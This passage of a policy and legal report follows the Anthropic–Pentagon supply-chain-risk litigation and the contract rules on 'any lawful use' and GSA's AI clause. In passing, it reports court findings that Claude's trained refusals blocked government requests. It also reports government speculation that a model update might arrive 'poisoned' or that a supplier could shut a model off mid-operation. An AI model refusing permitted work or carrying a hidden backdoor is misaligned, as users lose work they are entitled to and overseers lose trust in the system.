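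Lin held that, because the government had shown no emergency, due process required it to tell Anthropic its reasons and hear the company's answer before acting. She cited a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier, which held that Hesai, a Chinese technology company, was entitled to a chance to respond before the Pentagon labeled it a "Chinese military company". In Anthropic's case, a hearing could have corrected Michael's central mistake, which concerned the company's access to deployed models.

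In Lin's reading, Congress had aimed section 3252 at covert acts such as hacking. Anthropic had argued openly about a contract, and a supplier does not become a potential adversary when it "asks probing questions or stubbornly insists on particular contracting terms". The department had also skipped required steps. Hegseth had to tell Congress which less intrusive measures he had considered and why they would not work, but he sent six identical letters that did not discuss any. The department called its procedural errors harmless.

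Lin also found the government's explanation implausible, partly because it kept changing. On March 17 Michael told the court that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. A week later he wrote only about the risks of updates. By the summer, government lawyers were arguing that a future version might arrive "poisoned". But the department decides when to install each new version and tests it first, and it offered no evidence that these tests would miss a problem.

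The government had meanwhile kept dealing with Anthropic. In April, senior White House officials discussed working with the company on Mythos, a new model it was offering for cyber defense. News reports that Lin cited said the National Security Agency, which is part of the Department of War, had begun using it. It would be strange for officials to give sensitive cyber work to a company they believed might sabotage them, though they might reasonably trust Mythos to find software flaws and still not want Claude in weapons systems.

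The government's lawyers at first refused to agree to an order against Hegseth's ban on "any commercial activity," but the government later conceded that no law supported the ban.

Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, as well as its claims against some agencies that had taken no final action or no relevant action. But she found the company entitled to have the designation set aside and to a permanent injunction, which she refused to delay by a week. The department kept its right to end its contracts with Anthropic lawfully and choose another supplier.

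Thayer, who had filed a brief for the department in the other case, agreed with Lin that the words "national security" should not end a court's review. He objected that the ruling gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses. Lin's answer was that the department could switch suppliers. That answer is good for the department's direct purchases but less complete for Claude inside another contractor's product, where the department may not have chosen the model. Lin pointed to ordinary rules on subcontractors and noted that Michael's memo had not raised the issue.

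### The D.C. Circuit's ruling for the department

On September 25 the D.C. Circuit denied Anthropic's petitions by two votes to one. In the majority opinion, which Rao joined, Katsas held that the department had "ample support" for concluding that keeping Claude in its systems posed a risk under the 2018 law.

Katsas based this conclusion on Claude's constitution, its trained refusals, and Amodei's description of training that gives Claude an "identity, character, values, and personality". He said that such restrictions had stopped Claude from doing what government users asked "on more than one occasion", and that a recent dispute over a military operation had left the department unsure whether Claude "would perform as needed and intended".

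Anthropic had argued that the 2018 law was meant for hostile states and other bad actors, not for an American company that was open about its terms. The majority disagreed, defining "manipulate" as "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" as "to decline to grant or allow", according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Neither definition requires a bad motive, so the question was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". CCIA, a technology trade association, had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, so its criticism of the ruling is partisan, but it quotes the opinion at length.

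The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. Katsas wrote that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the department considered essential, not for supporting more regulation of AI. He also held that the department had satisfied due process by promptly telling the company about the exclusion and its reasons, then giving it a fair chance to object. The 2018 law allows notice after an exclusion when there is an urgent national security interest. Anthropic says in its brief that it received the formal determination, dated March 3, on March 19, ten days after it went to court.

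Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on the meaning of the law. She concluded from its text and history that Congress had meant to stop "nefarious actors" from committing "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means", as CCIA quoted her. She warned that under the majority's definition, a contractor willing and able to enforce terms the department finds unreasonable poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation.

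The statute's text supports arguments both for and against requiring bad intent. "Sabotage" and "maliciously" both imply it, and a general phrase at the end of a list usually covers things like those before it. But the list also includes extracting data, which a company could do for an innocent reason, and Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 although it had used "an adversary" in 2010. Frazier (2026) objected in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority had relied on a dictionary for key points when Congress's own statements described a different kind of threat.

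Henderson's warning about consequences is the stronger argument. Almost every software license forbids something, and a buyer can read the license before signing. If enforcing the license counts as manipulating the product, the law covers ordinary commercial disagreements as well as tampering, and only the department's restraint prevents it from using the law against both.

### The same facts in two courts

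Lin and Katsas reached different conclusions partly because they applied different statutes. Lin could be right that Anthropic was not "an adversary" trying to "subvert" a system, and Katsas could also be right that it was a "person" who might "manipulate" one. The two judges also described some of the same events differently.

Lin's ruling describes only one case of Claude refusing government requests, which involved the CDC's use of the commercial model in 2025. She looked for signs of sabotage in it and found none. Katsas considered whether Anthropic's restrictions could block government work. The CDC refusals are relevant to that question because they show that the restrictions can, whatever the motive, though the case reveals little about Claude Gov.

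The judges disagreed most about the question about a military operation, apparently the capture of Nicolás Maduro. Lin saw only an unexplained comment by an executive, and noted that Amodei had assured the department that the company had no objection. Katsas described a dispute over whether Anthropic's contractual bans covered the operation. Michael's memo does not fit that description well, because he wrote that the terms of service "clearly permitted" the use. The department could have been sure of its rights and still worried about whether Anthropic agreed, but Amodei's assurance should have reduced that worry.

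Anthropic's inability to reach deployed models mattered a great deal to Lin because it disproved the memo's main claim of danger, which Michael had made. The government no longer relied on that claim in her court, telling her that real-time access "is not DoW's true concern". Anthropic's lack of access weakens Katsas's reasoning about trained restrictions much less, because those restrictions remain in the model after the department installs it.

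The department can address Katsas's concern by testing the model for such refusals before relying on it. Testers cannot try every request a soldier might make, so some risk remains, but the same is true of every supplier's model. The government conceded before Lin that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" AI.

The two courts considered partly different questions about Anthropic's speech. Katsas rejected the idea that the department was punishing the company for supporting AI regulation, while Lin found that it was punishing the company for publicly criticizing the department's demands. Michael's memo contains evidence for both judges, since he cited the refused contract terms as well as the hostile press. When motives are mixed, the outcome depends on whether the government would have acted the same way without the speech, and on how far judges should trust its national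 security claims. Lin accepted that she owed the government deference but found nothing in the record to defer to. The majority in Washington gave Hegseth's judgment more weight.

### What the rulings mean for the January standard

Neither court struck down Hegseth's order to put "any lawful use" into contracts. Anthropic's suits challenged the penalty for refusing the clause, and Lin mentioned the January memo only as background. Her ruling leaves the department free to demand the clause and reject a supplier that refuses it, as long as it does not also label the supplier a saboteur or punish it for speaking out.

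The D.C. Circuit's ruling increases the business a supplier could lose by refusing the clause. If the department considers the clause essential and regards the supplier's limits as a security risk, it can exclude the company from other contractors' military work too. This matters to a developer like Anthropic, whose model reached the Pentagon largely through partners' platforms. Losing a $200 million agreement was minor for a company of its size, but losing every partner with a defense contract would be much worse.

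In a post on a conservative legal blog, *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a ‘Supply Chain Risk’*, Eastman (2026) wrote that the court had affirmed Hegseth's central point, that the Pentagon need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. This is a fair description of the holding, but the court did not decide whether the standard is wise. The majority wrote that the president and the secretary "must determine how best to balance the competing risks", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic*.

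The opinion also gives some legal support to the line in Hegseth's speech about models that "won't allow you to fight wars", because Katsas treated a model's trained refusals as part of the risk. The demand for objectivity got no such support. The government defended the designation on grounds of control and trust, and did not try to prove to Lin that Claude's answers were false or politically biased.

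Katsas's reasoning could also apply to companies that accepted the clause, such as OpenAI, which runs its own filters on the military's requests. A filter that blocks a request "declines to allow" it, so under the majority's definitions OpenAI might also be manipulating its product. The department would still have to find that excluding OpenAI was necessary and that no milder measure would be enough, and it has shown no wish to do so. A supplier's legal safety therefore depends heavily on whether the department objects to its limits, and the department could begin objecting later.

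### Rehearing and appeals

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case (rehearing en banc). It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree. Morse cited three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch. Three cases are a small sample, and courts rarely grant such requests, but a split decision on a little-used law is more likely than most to be reheard.

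The Ninth Circuit paused the government's appeal of the March injunction at both sides' request, to wait for the D.C. Circuit. An appeal of Lin's August ruling would also go to the Ninth Circuit, but it is unclear whether the government has filed one. The Ninth Circuit does not have to follow the D.C. Circuit's view of the First Amendment or due process. If it agreed with Lin, the two appeals courts would have reached opposite conclusions about the same events, making Supreme Court review more likely.

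The section 4713 exclusion remains in force until a court changes it. A victory in either court would make Anthropic eligible for defense work again or protect its business elsewhere, but it would not require the department to use Claude again.

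## From memo to contract rules by December 2026

Hegseth's January memo bound Pentagon officials but not their suppliers, who have to permit "any lawful use" only if their contracts include those words or similar ones. He therefore gave Mike Duffey, the Pentagon's purchasing chief, until July 8 to put standard language into contracts. Five months after that deadline, no standard Pentagon clause is publicly known. The closest published text came from a civilian agency, the General Services Administration (GSA), which dropped the "any lawful" wording from its draft in June.

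### The missing standard clause

*Pentagon Releases Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), a post on the law firm blog Inside Government Contracts, described the Pentagon's new contract language in February as "not yet publicly released". No text has surfaced since. Duffey may have sent contracting officers a clause without publishing it, or the department may be negotiating the wording contract by contract. OpenAI's contract allows "all lawful purposes", while Google's reportedly allows "any lawful government purpose". The difference suggests that the department had no fixed text in the spring, but both agreements came before the July deadline.

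Duffey had a quick way to issue a clause. Permanent changes to the Pentagon's purchasing regulation, the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), normally require public notice and comment, but a "class deviation" lets the department tell all its contracting officers to use different text in the meantime. *DFARS Overhaul Class Deviations*, a running summary by the law firm Wiley, describes how the department rewrote the regulation this way, effective February 1, 2026, and left the formal rulemaking for later.

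Duffey's organization used the same method in July for other matters. The Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026) told contracting officers how to treat the Chinese company Alibaba after a July 5 court order, and told them to remove some cybersecurity certification requirements from existing contracts. It took effect immediately and replaced a version less than a month old. The department could presumably have issued an AI clause just as fast.

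Under the rewritten DFARS, a standard clause would apply to commercial products only if the instructions for using it mention them. That condition matters for AI models because developers mostly sell them commercially. The regulation also doesn't govern "other transactions" such as the 2025 awards to four AI developers, so the department would have to negotiate the wording for those separately.

Without a published clause, the department can offer one company terms that it refuses another. That flexibility helps its negotiators, but it also means a new supplier cannot tell whether the department is demanding more than it did from OpenAI.

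### Pentagon guidance since January

The department has published contract language for the other half of Hegseth's standard. John Tenaglia, who also signed the July deviation, issued his templates for the Unbiased AI Principles on October 20. According to Harper, there are three:

- a memorandum in which the office that needs the model selects what the supplier must disclose
- text for solicitations, telling companies which documents to submit
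- contract language that officials can put into the description of the work

According to the guidance, a company reselling someone else's model will have less information about it than the developer does. The guidance was issued seven months after the White House's March 11 deadline for agencies to update their buying procedures. Harper does not mention "any lawful use" when describing the guidance.

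The templates implement Office of Management and Budget rules that exclude national security systems. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) lists open-source models among the other exclusions. Systems for routine payroll, logistics or personnel work do not count as national security systems, so a model that answers questions about leave on GenAI.mil would probably have to meet the White House's requirements. A model that ranks targets in Maven would be exempt, and any objectivity requirement for it would still come mainly from Hegseth's memo.

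It is unclear how far the CDAO has brought the department's older AI guidance into line with the memo. In March a law firm still listed the 2020 ethical principles among the policies that contractors had to know. In June Trump gave Hegseth 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons. That period ended by late September, but it is unclear whether Hegseth met the deadline.

*Governance as a “Blocker”*, a legal commentary on the memo, argues that Hegseth turned oversight from a baseline into "a negotiable exception", because a new board can waive testing and other safeguards. It also argues that "any lawful use" makes the government responsible for managing risks. Hegseth could accept the second point, since he wants the department, not its suppliers, to decide how to use AI. But the department then needs enough staff to manage those risks, and its responsible AI office was badly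 understaffed in February.

### GSA's March draft

On March 6, a week after Trump and Hegseth cut Anthropic off, GSA released a draft AI clause, 552.239-7001, for its Multiple Award Schedule. The Schedule is a catalog of contracts with prices and terms already agreed, and both military and civilian offices can order from it.

GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have given the government an irrevocable license to use a supplier's AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract. It would also have barred the system from refusing "to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the supplier's "discretionary policies", but would not have required the supplier to retrain the model to comply.

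This went further than Hegseth's order to Duffey, which concerned permission, not the model's behavior. The draft would have overridden a supplier's usage policy and forced the supplier to switch off some filters, but it would not have changed the model's training. Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026) similarly concluded that the ban would affect filters and other guardrails that operate while a model is in use, if they go beyond what the law requires. OpenAI could hardly have kept "full discretion" over classifiers that enforce its red lines under such a clause. A supplier would probably not have been in breach if its model refused a request because of its training.

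On objectivity, GSA copied much of Trump's order. Suppliers had to make "commercial efforts" to ensure that their systems were truthful and did not favor "ideological dogmas such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion". The government could test a system at any time with its own benchmarks, which it did not have to reveal, and a supplier could lose its contract over the results. If the government ended a contract because the supplier had failed to follow the principles, the supplier had to pay reasonable removal costs.

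The draft also required suppliers to report within seven days any change that substantially weakened a model's safety guardrails in ways affecting lawful use. GSA objected to guardrails that blocked the government's lawful requests, but it evidently wanted to know if others stopped working.

The law firm Burr & Forman wrote in *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* that GSA had "clearly written" the ban on refusals in response to the Anthropic dispute. The timing and wording support that reading for the license and the ban. The dispute doesn't explain the objectivity terms, because the White House had told agencies in December to add them to contracts.

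The draft's last paragraph allowed the agency and the supplier to revise the license by agreement for a particular order, so an agency could have accepted a ban on mass surveillance. That paragraph did not let them revise the objectivity terms.

### Contractors' objections and the revisions

Many companies that sell AI to the government do not make the model. Suppose a small firm sells an agency a search tool built on a large developer's model. Under the March draft, the firm would have been responsible for the developer's compliance, even if the developer would not negotiate its standard terms. Burr & Forman warned that such firms would have to ensure that their AI providers complied or stop using those providers' models on government work.

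GSA postponed the clause and extended the comment period to April 3, according to GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026). On June 17, it published a revised draft without the "any lawful Government purpose" license. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that the revised clause would let the government use a model only for the purposes and scope of work in the contract or order. An agency that bought a model to summarize public comments would not gain the right to use it for surveillance. GSA also removed the reference to diversity, equity and inclusion and replaced a ban on foreign AI with a preference for American models.

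PSC (2026), a contractors' association, welcomed the narrower license but still wanted clearer limits on the clause's scope and a phased start. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reported more than 75 comments, some of them harsher. Palantir called it "fundamentally flawed and irrational" to hold an AI platform provider responsible for models it does not control, and asked GSA to withdraw the rule. Nvidia objected that the publisher of an open model might have duties for government data it would never receive. A contractors' coalition said its members could not guarantee a model's neutrality.

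That last objection applies to the Pentagon's standard too. A developer can at least change its model's training, but a company that builds military software on top of the model usually can't. The company can test the model and report the results, or choose another one. A requirement to do those things would be easier to enforce than a promise that the model is neutral.

GSA issued its final language on September 28 as a class deviation from its own regulation. Contracting officers could use it immediately, and it became mandatory for new contracts on October 19. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) described several further changes, which the table compares with the earlier drafts.

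| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectivity | "Commercial efforts" to follow the Unbiased AI Principles | Developed and monitored under the principles | "Reasonable efforts" to prioritize accuracy and objectivity |
| Government's right to suspend use | Until the supplier fixes performance problems | Until the supplier fixes performance problems | At any time |
| Supplier's share of removal costs after termination for cause | Reasonable costs | Reasonable costs, with a cap, after written notice | No more than 25 percent of the affected order |

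GSA also deleted the ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments" but kept the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Suppliers must still provide, on request, documents and testing methods related to the Unbiased AI Principles, although the clause no longer lists the principles.

Jessica Tillipman, the procurement law professor, greeted the change with "Hallelujah" and said it reflected "how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually" (Will 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported testing for bias but did not know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought officials could still use the duty of objectivity to put political pressure on a supplier, though they would have less opportunity than before.

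Will's account of the final terms mentions neither a license for any lawful purpose nor a ban on refusals. But the clause overrides conflicting supplier policies, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). The effect on suppliers' usage limits depends on the rights the contract gives the government. For example, if a contract covers only summarizing public comments, a supplier's ban on surveillance doesn't conflict with it.

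GSA planned to add the clause to its catalog on November 6. A formal rulemaking with another comment period is to follow, and until then the clause is a policy that GSA can rescind. A Pentagon office that orders a model through the catalog could be subject to both GSA's terms and the department's demand for "any lawful use", which the office would have to write into the order.

Civilian agencies can also still buy Claude. In late October, GSA expanded its agreement with Anthropic to give federal agencies a 40 percent discount on usage charges, with no minimum purchase (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). At the time, another part of the government was excluding Anthropic's models as a security risk.

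### What Congress has done

A new statute would change the effect of "any lawful use" without anyone renegotiating a contract. If Congress barred the Pentagon from buying Americans' location records without a warrant, searching records bought that way would stop being a lawful use under every supplier's agreement, including xAI's. Supporters of the clause can fairly call this an advantage, but it depends on Congress passing such a law.

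The duty to report waivers of Directive 3000.09 is already law, but the other measures were unfinished at last report. In mid-October, the provisions on autonomous and nuclear weapons were still only in the Senate committee's text. They could still be changed or dropped, because the House and Senate must agree on one defense bill before Trump can sign it. Bills on purchased data will lapse if they have not passed when the current Congress ends in early January.

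The Senate committee's provisions on weapons would restrict the military directly. They would not give a developer the right to set its own limits, or protect it from a supply chain designation if it tried. Democratic senators have pressed Hegseth on suppliers' terms mainly through letters. In July, Elizabeth Warren requested the full contracts, which would have shown whether the department offers every supplier the same wording, but a letter from one senator cannot compel him to produce them.

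Congress could also strengthen the safeguards against careless designations. The department's July class deviation repeats the existing safeguards under section 3252. It still assigns the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, although Emil Michael wrote the assessment of Anthropic. Stricter rules would help only if the secretary followed them, and the California court found that Hegseth had skipped required steps.

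### Selling a model to the Pentagon now

A developer putting its first model on the Pentagon's secret networks would face many rules that have little to do with AI. The National Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Defense Contracting* (2026) describes AI contracting as existing defense rules on cybersecurity, data rights, export controls, supply chains and ethics applied to a new technology. Some of these rules became lighter in 2026. The July deviation suspended a November expansion of cybersecurity certification, though suppliers that handle sensitive information must still meet the underlying security standard. Revised pricing rules that month also exempted companies new to defense work from submitting certified cost data in most cases.

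The developer should expect to accept some version of "any lawful use". Hegseth's memo orders officials to demand it, and all eight companies that the department announced for its classified networks in May had agreed to lawful use in some form. Under Trump's June memorandum, agencies must also ensure that no supplier can disable or secretly modify an AI system. For use outside national security systems, the developer will probably have to document how its model meets the Unbiased AI Principles.

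Judging by the public agreements, much is still negotiable. A developer could ask for what OpenAI got, including control of its own filters and a ban on deliberately tracking Americans. It could also try to add a definition of "lawful" based on the laws in force on a fixed date, a right to learn how the military uses the model, or a faster way to settle disputes. The department seems more willing to accept limits it can describe as consistent with lawful use than exceptions to lawful use.

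The department's bargaining position has improved since February, when it depended on Claude for its most sensitive work. In April, White House officials were drafting a memo that urged national security agencies to use several AI providers and avoid relying on one (Bloomberg Law's *White House AI Memo Hits Issues in Anthropic-Pentagon Feud* (2026)). With several suppliers available, the department can more easily walk away from a developer that insists on a limit. But in October, Toh and Mullins's *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (2026) questioned whether the department had found an adequate replacement for Claude, despite Michael's claim that nearly all the classified work had moved. If they are right, a developer with a much better model could still ask for better terms.

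The D.C. Circuit's September ruling for the department could make contractors more careful about publicizing disputes with the department, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*. Amodei's public objections in February helped reveal what the department was asking for, and OpenAI published its amendment on surveillance soon afterward. If suppliers now keep such disagreements private, outsiders will find it even harder to learn the terms of military AI contracts.
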